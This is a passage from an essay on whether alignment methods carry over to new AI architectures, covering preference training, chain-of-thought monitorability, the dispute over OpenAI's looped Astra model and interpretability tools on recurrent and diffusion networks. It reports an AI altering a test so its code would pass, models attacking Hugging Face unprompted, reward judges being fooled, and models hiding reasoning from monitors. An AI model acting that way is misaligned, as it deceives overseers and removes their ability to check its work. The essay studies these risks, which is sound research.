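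In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) moved from training on one task to training on whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked its outputs. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

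| | Games and robots, 2017 | Language models, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A network with random weights | A pretrained language model |
| What people compare | Two short clips | Two to nine pieces of text |
| What the reward model scores | Each moment, added up over a clip | A whole answer |
| Main guard against exploiting the reward model | New comparisons throughout training | A penalty for drifting, plus new batches of comparisons |
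| Source of comparisons | Brief task descriptions for contractors | Trained labellers in close contact with researchers |

The core of the method survived. People still compare outputs, a reward model still learns from the comparisons by essentially the same formula, and reinforcement learning still trains the system to earn higher reward. This is the direct transfer that Hua describes, and it counts against Gauthier's fear that safety methods are useless once the technology changes. However, the transfer took two years to reach a first version and nearly five to reach InstructGPT, with several of the same people working on it throughout. The example is also hand-picked, because people remember preference training for having survived, so it provides little evidence about what share of the safety methods of 2017 did.

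### What developers have replaced since

Preference training is still a normal stage in making a chatbot, but later reinforcement learning on checkable tasks now does more to build reasoning ability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls checkable rewards the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. These rewards do not depend on a learned judge, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that learned judges "can be flattered, padded, and fooled".

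Preferences remain useful where no program can check the result, and they can also be combined with correctness checks. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) ranks a model's answers by correctness and uses a preference-based score only to order answers that are equally correct. This method did better than the standard methods it was compared with on mathematics and two medical tasks.

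Developers have also replaced many of the human judges with AI. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, comparisons made by AI can match human ones for summaries and dialogue at much lower cost, although many systems keep some human supervision as an anchor. *RubricHub* (2026) describes training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking open-ended work. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a reasoning model as the reward model, which writes out its thinking before it gives a score. These judges are language models, but they could also compare the behaviour of a new kind of AI, provided they understood it well enough.

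Another change, direct preference optimisation (DPO), removes the reward model. With the drift penalty above, the ideal model would multiply each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The reward for an answer therefore equals β × log(π/ρ) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so DPO replaces the reward in the 2017 formula with β × log(π/ρ) and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, the formula gives the preferred answer a 4 in 5 chance of winning the comparison.

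DPO is simpler, but it depends more on how a model produces its output, because it needs the probability of a whole answer. For an ordinary language model, developers can easily calculate this by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token. A diffusion language model does not write from left to right, so they have to estimate the answer's probability instead. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that the developers of one such model, LLaDA 1.5, had to find ways to make these estimates less noisy before training on preferences, though the goal of the training stayed the same. Developers of image and video generators adapted preference training in a similar way, and *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3 and several large video models among those whose developers now use it.

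Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) found in *DiffuGuard* that diffusion language models keep some of their safety behaviour but also have weaknesses of their own. More encouragingly for transfer, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared 32 open models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* and found that reasoning ability and training methods mattered more for safety than size or architecture. But the models' architectures ranged only from ordinary transformers to hybrids, a much smaller difference than a change of paradigm would bring.

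### Whether preference training entrenched language models

Preference training is also the main example behind the claim that alignment work entrenches the current paradigm. The argument is that GPT-3 often ignored instructions or drifted off topic, and preference training turned it into something people would pay for. The money then went into larger language models and the people who build them, which added to the increasing returns around transformers. Some critics of alignment work on current models point out that GPT-3 was too weak to threaten humanity, and argue that investors would have been far less interested if it had stayed wildly misaligned.

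Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that, for the work the company's customers wanted, spending more on alignment was then a better investment than training larger models.

Christiano (2023) defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argued that RLHF had done little so far for companies' income, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway once it mattered. A commenter on the post disagreed. ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, and the commenter thought preference training was almost the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had affected AI about as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have.

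Christiano gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had made it easy to use and opened it to everyone, and the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3 without the public noticing. The critic had guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, so Christiano put the $10 billion increase at about 2% to 5%. He guessed that this might bring powerful AI forward by a week or two. The critic, who expected much of the extra money to go directly into building such AI, guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

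Their main factual disagreement is whether imitation would have produced an equally good product. The thread compares OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which learned by imitation, with text-davinci-003, which had preference training. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them. But the newer model may also have had different pretraining data. The older one had no reward model but still relied on human judgements of quality, because it imitated outputs that human reviewers had rated highly.

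The InstructGPT experiments are better evidence, because the models compared all started from GPT-3. In about 73% of comparisons, labellers preferred the full InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size that had only been trained to imitate example answers. That is hard to describe as "nearly as well". Simpler substitutes did recover some of the benefit, though. InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but only 71% when GPT-3 got a prompt with a few worked examples. All of these figures measure labellers' preferences rather than sales.

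Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, seemed to be a natural experiment in early 2023. Commenters believed that Microsoft had released it without preference training, and it behaved so erratically that the critic called it "economically unviable". But the commenters were guessing about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter blamed poor imitation training, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without preference training did not. Some users found its behaviour charming.

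The critic noted that by the time of ChatGPT only one other lab, Anthropic, had built a comparable training system, and its staff included some of the same people. That suggests the alignment researchers did affect whether or when the method was developed. But they were not the only people with the idea. Ziegler and colleagues mention another team that was training a summariser at the same time against a reward learned from human ratings. And OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 before InstructGPT, whose training prompts came mostly from those customers. Language models would very probably have become commercial products without preference training, though perhaps later and in a less polished form.

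Language models could be sold sooner without AI development becoming locked in to them. The estimates in weeks concern how soon powerful AI arrives, and they would be the same if every approach had received an equal boost. Lock-in requires that the money gave language models an advantage over a better design that developers could otherwise have pursued. Preference training does not itself favour transformers, as its use on robots and image generators shows, and developers with plenty of money from chatbots have since replaced much of the transformer's attention. In Arthur's model, a small head start can decide the outcome only while the rival is still close enough to win. To show that preference training had this effect, one would have to identify a rival that was close enough in 2022.

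## Readable reasoning and OpenAI's Astra model

Chain-of-thought monitoring probably depends more on the current paradigm than any other widely used alignment method. It requires a system that writes out its reasoning in words people can read and can't reason at length without writing. Preference training could move from simulated robots to language models because it needs little more than a system whose outputs people can compare.

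Companies value readable reasoning because it can reveal things that a record of actions can miss. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) describes an AI that wrote in its chain of thought that it would "fudge" a test, then altered the test so that its existing code would pass. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. A policy researcher quoted in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

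### Why a transformer has to write things down

Information moves through a transformer's layers in one direction. Layer 40's output for one token can feed into layer 41 and above, for that token and later ones, but it can get back to layer 1 only through a written token, which enters there as new input.

If each step of a problem takes five layers, a model with 60 layers can do 12 steps before it has to write something down. A 100-step problem then takes at least nine passes through the network, and the model has to write at least eight intermediate results before it can answer.

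*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) based a safety argument on this limit. Its 41 authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They argued that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on hard enough tasks, and that people can normally understand what it writes because pretraining taught it to use words as people do. On easier tasks a model may still write out its reasoning from habit, but this gives weaker protection because a model that doesn't need the text might stop writing it. They left open whether the most serious harms require hard reasoning.

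They called the resulting visibility "fragile" and described several ways to lose it. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers might let the written reasoning drift away from readable English. Training a model directly on how its reasoning looks might teach it to write reasoning that looks good. Training on the final answers could have a similar effect, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answers. A new architecture might also let the model reason at length without writing anything. Only this last possibility requires departing from the ordinary transformer.

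The paper asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If a developer went ahead with an architecture whose reasoning people could not monitor, the paper asked it to explain the decision in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release.

### Counting hidden steps

Opaque serial depth measures how much reasoning can stay hidden. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, along the longest path between two points that people can read. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. For example, adding eight numbers takes three steps because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the four sums in pairs, then add the last two sums.

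Formally, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same result. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper limit on depth from the network's actual architecture. For Google's Gemma 3 27B processing a text of the maximum length, the limit is 11,662 operations.

Their formulas also show how much the architecture matters. The table below applies them to a model with 60 layers that reasons over 10,000 tokens. The counts are in layers and exclude the arithmetic inside each one. The looped model was added for comparison.

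| Design | Longest hidden computation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 60 |
| Transformer looped four times | 240 |
| Recurrent network | about 10,060 |
| Transformer that feeds its internal numbers back in place of written words | 600,000 |
| Model with a lasting memory that people cannot read | No fixed limit |
| Diffusion language model, if people can read its drafts | 60 |

The figure for a recurrent network assumes that the network has to update its running summary one token at a time. The linear-attention layers in today's hybrids mostly avoid this constraint, because a circuit can combine their updates in pairs, as it did with the eight numbers. The diffusion figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a half-finished draft may be readable and still not explain how the model is reaching its answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also accept that deciding what counts as readable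 takes judgement.

Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, proposed that an AI relies primarily on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in a row without passing through words. By his count, one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so this limit would allow about 250 passes in a row. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues count each small addition inside a layer, and on their count the same limit would allow only about eight passes of Gemma 3 27B. A limit on hidden depth therefore means little until everyone counts the same way. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a specific method.

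Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, who also co-wrote the paper, objected to limits of this size however people count. He had been asking experts in circuit complexity, the study of what circuits of a given size and depth can compute, and they agreed that limiting depth achieves much only if the limit is "very low". Irving called a depth limit in the hundreds "a fake bound".

Some experimental evidence supports him. A model's no-CoT time horizon is how long a person would need for the longest tasks the model can do without a chain of thought. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay from September 2026, cites experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled this horizon. At that rate, doubling the number of layers would multiply the horizon by about six. However, the experiments had several confounding factors, and repeating the same layers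 probably helps less than adding new ones. Joey Yudelson made a less worrying rough estimate from the same kind of data, that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to get past monitors on one set of sabotage tests.

### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model, Astra, as a looped transformer. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that looping gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model, but also reduces the model's need to write notes to itself.

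Safety researchers reacted at once. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry".

A few hours after the report, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra used looping. He blamed "confused reporting" and said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability".

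His figure is useful evidence because looping is not dangerous in itself. A 32-layer model that runs its layers twice is no deeper than a 64-layer model that runs them once. But GPT-4 is an odd baseline, because the change from recent models matters most. If Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were half as deep as GPT-4, Astra could be four times as deep as Sol without contradicting Pachocki's statement. The details of the design matter too. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* argues that some looped models can carry hidden reasoning from one token to the next, so that its depth grows with the length of the text.

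Greenblatt also warned that Astra might have a "dial" for the number of loops, which OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. An ordinary transformer has no such dial, since making it deeper means adding layers and paying for the extra training. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, used an average of 32 loops in training and only very rarely 64, yet the finished model could use 64 effectively.

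Other critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further, others might", and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Hashim reports that some people regard any step that weakens monitorability as "crossing the Rubicon", because they want a norm that companies never sacrifice monitorability for performance.

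So far, larger looped models have used fewer loops. ByteDance's Ouro uses four, and Loopie, larger still at 20 billion parameters, uses two. These counts come from a literature summary Claude Fable wrote for the September essay, and Fable found no direct test at the scale of frontier models. The low counts make a race to hundreds of loops look less likely, at least while using a few loops remains most efficient.

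Several people in this dispute had co-authored the same 2025 paper, which warned about this and asked developers to report on it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki was a co-author. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo were also co-authors.

Astra's system card then confirmed that the model was harder to monitor. One test measured controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. High controllability is a bad sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave things out. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The UK AI Security Institute also estimated Astra's no-CoT time horizon on mathematics at about 30 minutes, though it warned that some test problems might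 have been in the training data.

OpenAI attributed the decline to greater intelligence, not to looping. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that this is the whole explanation, because the decline was larger than earlier trends suggested. He would have expected a time horizon of five to nine minutes given Astra's general abilities. He also points out that OpenAI's explanation would be worse news if correct, because a company can remove looping from its next model but is unlikely to make that model less intelligent. If OpenAI is right, he thinks chain-of-thought monitoring probably won't last another year unless someone finds a way to improve it.

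Pachocki had already said that monitorability was getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, he called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Mowshowitz reads the essay as confirming that OpenAI is still betting mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring.

The episode only modestly supports the claim that alignment work entrenches the current paradigm. OpenAI says it limited looping to keep Astra's reasoning readable, so a safety method did influence the design of a frontier model. But OpenAI still departed from the ordinary transformer by adopting looping, even though it relied heavily on that method.

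### What makes a model harder to monitor

A broader study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), followed on 10 November. It examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. It tracked two proxies for monitorability. The first was controllability, or how much control a model has over what it writes in its chain of thought. The second was how capable a model is without a chain of thought, since a model that does well without one has less need to write out its reasoning.

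Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase controllability. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they get more intelligent.

They judged pretraining by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so this finding suggests that developers could keep the ordinary transformer and still lose readable reasoning simply by doing pretraining well. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. That evidence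 is a correlation, and better-pretrained models may also be better in other ways.

The finding on architecture is in slight tension with OpenAI's account of Astra. Both can be right if looping generally reduces monitorability but Astra uses too little of it to matter. The researchers also acknowledge that the proxies have limits, since a model that can reason without writing, or leave things out of its chain of thought, won't necessarily do so.

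OpenAI's findings on reinforcement learning have changed quickly. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, gave little reason to think it did harm. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability falls quickly with more post-training, which was good news. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* puts the fall during one kind of reinforcement learning at more than a factor of ten. By November, reinforcement learning was among the things that could increase controllability. The results need not conflict, since they may depend on the model and the training tasks. But a rule written in March about which training methods are safe would have needed reconsidering by the end of the year.

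### Tests on looped models

Outside researchers cannot change the number of loops in Astra, but they can in some small open models. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran two versions of Ouro with four, six and eight loops. In most tests, the question included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. An AI monitor then read the chain of thought and judged whether the model had relied on the guess.

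Their score adjusts for questions the model would have got right anyway. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly without the guess and 80% with it. The guess then accounts for at least half of the correct answers. If the monitor detects reliance on the guess in 30% of the correct answers, the score is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%.

In a stress test that discouraged the models from mentioning the guess, the smaller Ouro became harder to monitor as the number of loops increased from four to eight. Its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks stayed roughly level. Neither accuracy nor the length of the chain of thought explained the drops.

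Wang and colleagues also compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary transformers of similar size or depth. Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 78.8% in the same stress test, while the ordinary models ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. The models had different training data and abilities, so this comparison is less reliable than the one within Ouro.

The results partly support both sides of the Astra dispute. A model that runs its layers twice was no harder to monitor than ordinary models, which supports Pachocki. Increasing the number of loops in an already trained model reduced monitorability on some tasks, as Greenblatt feared. However, the Ouro models have only 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, and they normally use four loops, so running them with six or eight may produce effects that a model trained with that many loops would not show.

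### Keeping reasoning readable on purpose

Some people want developers to stay with readable reasoning even if another design performs better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to count the harm to monitoring as a significant disadvantage of latent reasoning, at least until tools for looking inside models provide similar insight. A developer might, for example, turn down a change that made its model slightly more capable but much less readable. The Forum treats the harm to monitoring as one consideration among many. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) go further in *Suspicious Minds*, writing that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability".

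This would be a chosen lock-in, without the increasing returns that kept QWERTY in place. A developer that keeps its models readable may instead let competitors overtake it with cheaper, less readable ones. Without some agreement or rule, developers could stop keeping their models readable.

Delaney and colleagues use "monitorability tax" to mean the overall burden on a developer of keeping its models monitorable, compared with the benefit to society. The size of this tax is uncertain. Kahn mentions studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but the more closely matched comparison from September found a saving of no more than 18% in training. The tax can also include extra computation when a model answers. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that a smaller model can match a larger one and be easier to monitor if it reasons for longer, which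 uses more computation. Readable reasoning is also easier for competitors to copy, which gives developers a reason besides performance to prefer hidden reasoning.

An example shows why the size of the tax matters. Suppose there are five companies, and each one that gives up readable reasoning saves 3 units but makes AI less safe, which leaves all five companies 2 units worse off. A company that gives it up gains 3 − 2 = 1, whatever the others do. But if all five give it up, each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7. This is a coordination problem, and a binding agreement to keep reasoning readable would leave all of them better off.

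If the saving were 1 unit, no company would want to give up readable reasoning, and publishing test results might be enough to ensure they keep it. At 12, all five would gain from giving it up together, so they would have no reason to agree to keep it. If that would still harm the public, a government would have to intervene. Delaney and colleagues therefore consider voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements, as well as ways to verify that developers comply.

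Any agreement also has to specify what developers must preserve. A ban on looping would be easy to understand, but it would forbid running the 32-layer model twice while permitting the equally deep 64-layer model, repeating the mistake of nuclear rules that assumed light-water reactors. A limit on opaque serial depth is closer to what people care about and leaves developers free to change the architecture. But if the limit only required each generation of models to stay "within a factor of two" of the last, depth could increase sixteenfold in four generations. The limit would therefore have to be a fixed number, and if Irving's objection is right, a number low enough to give real assurance might rule out models that companies already sell.

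Part of the case against preserving readable reasoning whatever the tradeoff comes from the people who first warned about losing it. Korbak and colleagues thought it plausible, though far from clear, that training a model's reasoning directly could make the model much better aligned. A developer that had promised never to train the chain of thought directly would have to forgo this improvement. They thought a developer might reasonably accept, for example, a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large improvement in alignment.

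A stronger reason for doubt is that rejecting new architectures might not preserve monitorability. If better pretraining erodes monitorability, as OpenAI's November study indicates, a developer could keep its current architecture and still end up with a model it cannot monitor well. Freezing the architecture would then only delay the problem. That delay could still justify a modest sacrifice, since researchers need time to develop other ways of overseeing models, but it would not justify a large and permanent one.

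Developers may be able to restore some of the monitorability they lose. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. This stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no practice at evading one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and the training made all three easier to monitor. These results don't show whether it would work on a model like Astra, which became harder to monitor as it became more capable. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* suggests designing models that reason more in writing while remaining competitive with those that don't. If that succeeded, keeping reasoning readable would put developers at less of a disadvantage, which would reduce the need for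 an agreement.

Overseers might also be able to monitor models without readable reasoning. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained small models to reason either in writing or in their internal numbers, then tried to detect when a hint had changed a model's answer. Their success depended more on the task and on how much access the monitor had to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written. The most consistent monitor was a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input. But the researchers trained the probe on examples of the very behaviour it was meant to detect, whereas a person reading a chain of thought can notice misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated.

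Probes can also give a false impression of success. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a tiny looped model on a task that leaked information about the reward, then placed a probe at every loop. Every probe scored perfectly, but so did control probes on the model before this training and control probes given only the input. This suggests that the probes detected the leak and revealed nothing about the model's reasoning.

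## Interpretability tools on image, recurrent and diffusion networks

If AI systems stop reasoning in readable text, overseers will rely more on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Kind worried that today's interpretability tools might not apply to other networks. Researchers can partly check this, because they have already tried tools from image networks on transformers, and tools from transformers on recurrent networks and diffusion language models.

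### From image networks to transformers

Olah and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In *Zoom In*, they argued that such networks contain features, which are internal signals for something a person can recognise, such as a curve or a dog's head. Features connect to form circuits, which compute new features from simpler ones. For example, a circuit can combine detectors for dog heads facing different ways into a detector for dog heads at any angle. The group also claimed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, which they called universality. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, reports curve-detecting neurons in every vision model the group had explored in detail.

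Other neurons were harder to interpret. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a summary of the work, mentions some that respond to both cars and dogs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and letting the features overlap.

Olah's next group, at Anthropic, turned to transformers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote that the circuits approach "needs to be significantly rethought" for language models. Attention heads, which move information from one token to another, were unlike anything in an image network. The other main components, the MLP layers, hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the team found few neurons in them that made sense on their own. It therefore began with toy transformers that had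 only attention heads and at most two layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers and both kinds of component.

Much of the method was new. Every layer of a transformer reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. Because these results are added together, the team could rewrite a small model's output as a sum of paths and study each one separately. A one-layer model with 12 attention heads has 13 paths, one directly from the current token to the prediction and one through each head.

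This led the team to induction heads, which let a model repeat a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if a model splits the name Dursley into "Durs" and "ley", a head in the first layer stores information at each token about the one before it, so the position of "ley" records that it followed "Durs". When "Durs" appears again, a head in the second layer uses that record to attend to "ley" and raises its probability of coming next. The mechanism works even on repeated strings of random tokens, and Elhage and colleagues found similar heads in large models.

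Superposition carried over too, and looked like a bigger problem than before. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers together have about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so their signals have to share those dimensions.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth saw this history as a warning. He wrote that Olah's team had restarted from "roughly square zero" on transformers, apart from some hard-to-define skills, and he expected the same to happen at the next change. A reader replied that the team had made a lot of progress quickly, probably because skills and principles had transferred, and that the idea of circuits seemed to have transferred well.

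Wentworth is right about the findings and much of the method. A curve detector doesn't help us understand a language model, and studying such a model one neuron at a time mostly failed. The reply is right about the concepts, since the team still looked for features and circuits and already knew about superposition. The team's speed is weaker evidence because, although its transformer paper came 21 months after *Zoom In*, nobody knows how long a team with no experience of image networks would have taken.

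At least one later tool, the sparse autoencoder, works on both text and images. It is a small extra network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a long list, which helps to untangle superposition. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard tool for language models and cites studies that used it to find and edit concepts inside image generators.

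### From transformers to recurrent networks

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied three transformer interpretability tools to Mamba and RWKV, which are recurrent networks (RNNs) that carry a fixed-size summary from token to token. Belrose had helped to develop two of the tools.

Contrastive activation addition changes a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector to its residual stream. To compute the vector, researchers give the model two copies of each of a set of multiple-choice questions, one with the answer they want filled in and the other with the opposite answer. One question, for instance, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The steering vector is the average difference between the model's activations on the two copies. Adding it while the model runs should push the model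 towards the kind of answer the researchers want.

Steering worked on the recurrent networks, though somewhat less strongly than on transformers. The largest shift in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba was about 15 percentage points, on questions about survival instinct. In a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, the largest was about 20 points, on made-up facts. Steering didn't change either model's tendency to flatter users much. RWKV responded less than Llama 2, a transformer, but more steadily.

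Researchers can also steer a recurrent network through its running summary, which a transformer lacks. Paulo and colleagues asked RWKV for a story about dogs and added a vector for "use French" to the summary just before it answered. The model wrote the story in French. Steering the summary and the residual stream together had slightly more effect than steering either alone.

Another tool, the tuned lens, shows what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. The simpler logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to an earlier layer's numbers. This can work poorly because earlier layers may store information in a different form, so the tuned lens learns a small translation for each layer and applies it first. On both recurrent networks, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth,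 as they do in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, it mostly returned the token the model had just read. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of the same table to turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into tokens.

In the last experiment, Paulo and colleagues tested whether a probe can find the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. They trained Mamba to answer truthfully when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. The score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 50%. Averaged over several tasks, six kinds of probe scored 71% to 78% on Mamba and 52% to 75% on the matching transformer. On two of the arithmetic tasks, most probes did little better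 than guessing in either model. A detector that looked for unusual internal activity did slightly worse on Mamba than on the transformer.

Paulo and colleagues concluded that the tools work largely "out-of-the-box". One reason is that Mamba and RWKV, like transformers, have a residual stream, which is the part these tools use. The tuned lens, for example, depends on each layer making a small addition to a running total and does not depend on attention. The result therefore suggests that the tools could also work on new architectures that keep the residual stream, but it provides little evidence about those that do not.

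A tool that follows a calculation through every component is more likely to break. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba. This method traces a model's output backwards to find how much each input word contributed. The contributions should add up to the output, but a basic version of the method failed this test at three of Mamba's components.

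One of the three multiplies two signals. If the signals are 3 and 4, the output is 12. The basic method credits each signal with its value times the effect of a small change in it, which is 3 × 4 for one and 4 × 3 for the other. The credits add up to 24, twice the output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fixed this by treating half of the output as a constant, so that each signal gets 6. The repairs take little code, and the same rules can apply to other models with similar components. But someone had to notice the faults first, because the unrepaired method still produces explanations, even though they are unreliable.

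Paulo and colleagues did not look for circuits, but *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) mentions work that did, and that found one in Mamba already known from a small transformer. The circuit completes sentences such as "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" with the other person's name. The paper also cites studies from 2025 and 2026 of models that feed their internal numbers back in instead of writing out their reasoning. In those studies, researchers could read some of the intermediate steps with the logit lens, and altering the internal numbers changed the models' behaviour in the expected way.

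The 2024 tests did not include hybrids of attention and recurrent layers. Paulo and colleagues considered one but left it out because it contained ordinary attention. Tools that work on each kind of layer separately will probably work on a mixture, but tracing a circuit that runs through both kinds might require two sets of methods.

### How DiffusionGemma writes

DiffusionGemma, which Google released on 10 June 2026 according to SiliconANGLE's *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model* (2026), is a more direct test of whether overseers can follow a new kind of reasoning. It writes in blocks of 256 tokens:

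1. It fills the block, called a canvas, with random tokens.
2. The network reads the prompt and the whole canvas, then gives every position a probability for each possible token.
3. A sampling program draws a token for each position. It keeps those the network is surest about and replaces the rest with new random tokens.
4. The network reads the revised canvas and the process repeats, up to 48 times. It stops early once the predictions are confident and have stopped changing, usually after about 12 rounds.
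5. The finished block becomes a fixed part of the text, and the model starts on the next one.

Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* attributes DiffusionGemma's speed to its use of computing power that would otherwise sit idle. An ordinary model spends most of its time loading weights from memory, so writing one token for a single user takes nearly as long as writing one token for each of 256 users. DiffusionGemma uses the spare capacity to work on 256 tokens for the same user. Because it starts from random tokens instead of blanks, it can also change any word until the block is finished, whereas in the older method a word stays once the model has filled it in.

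Each round passes the next a readable canvas and, for each position, a list of numbers that summarises the network's guesses. If the network gave "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30%, the list is 0.7 times the numbers that stand for "cat" plus 0.3 times those for "dog". The canvas might show only "cat", or a random token, while the list still reflects both possibilities. In principle, the network could use these lists to carry out a long line of reasoning that never appears in the text.

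### Whether people can read the steps in between

Engels and colleagues measured how much reasoning could stay hidden in this way, using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation without a readable step. The upper limit is 21,235 operations for Gemma 4, the transformer that Google converted into DiffusionGemma. If nothing between DiffusionGemma's rounds counts as readable, its limit over all 48 rounds is 608,016, or 28.6 times Gemma 4's. With the usual 12 to 16 rounds, it would be about a third of that, still nearly ten times Gemma 4's. If everything that passes between rounds counts as readable, the limit falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

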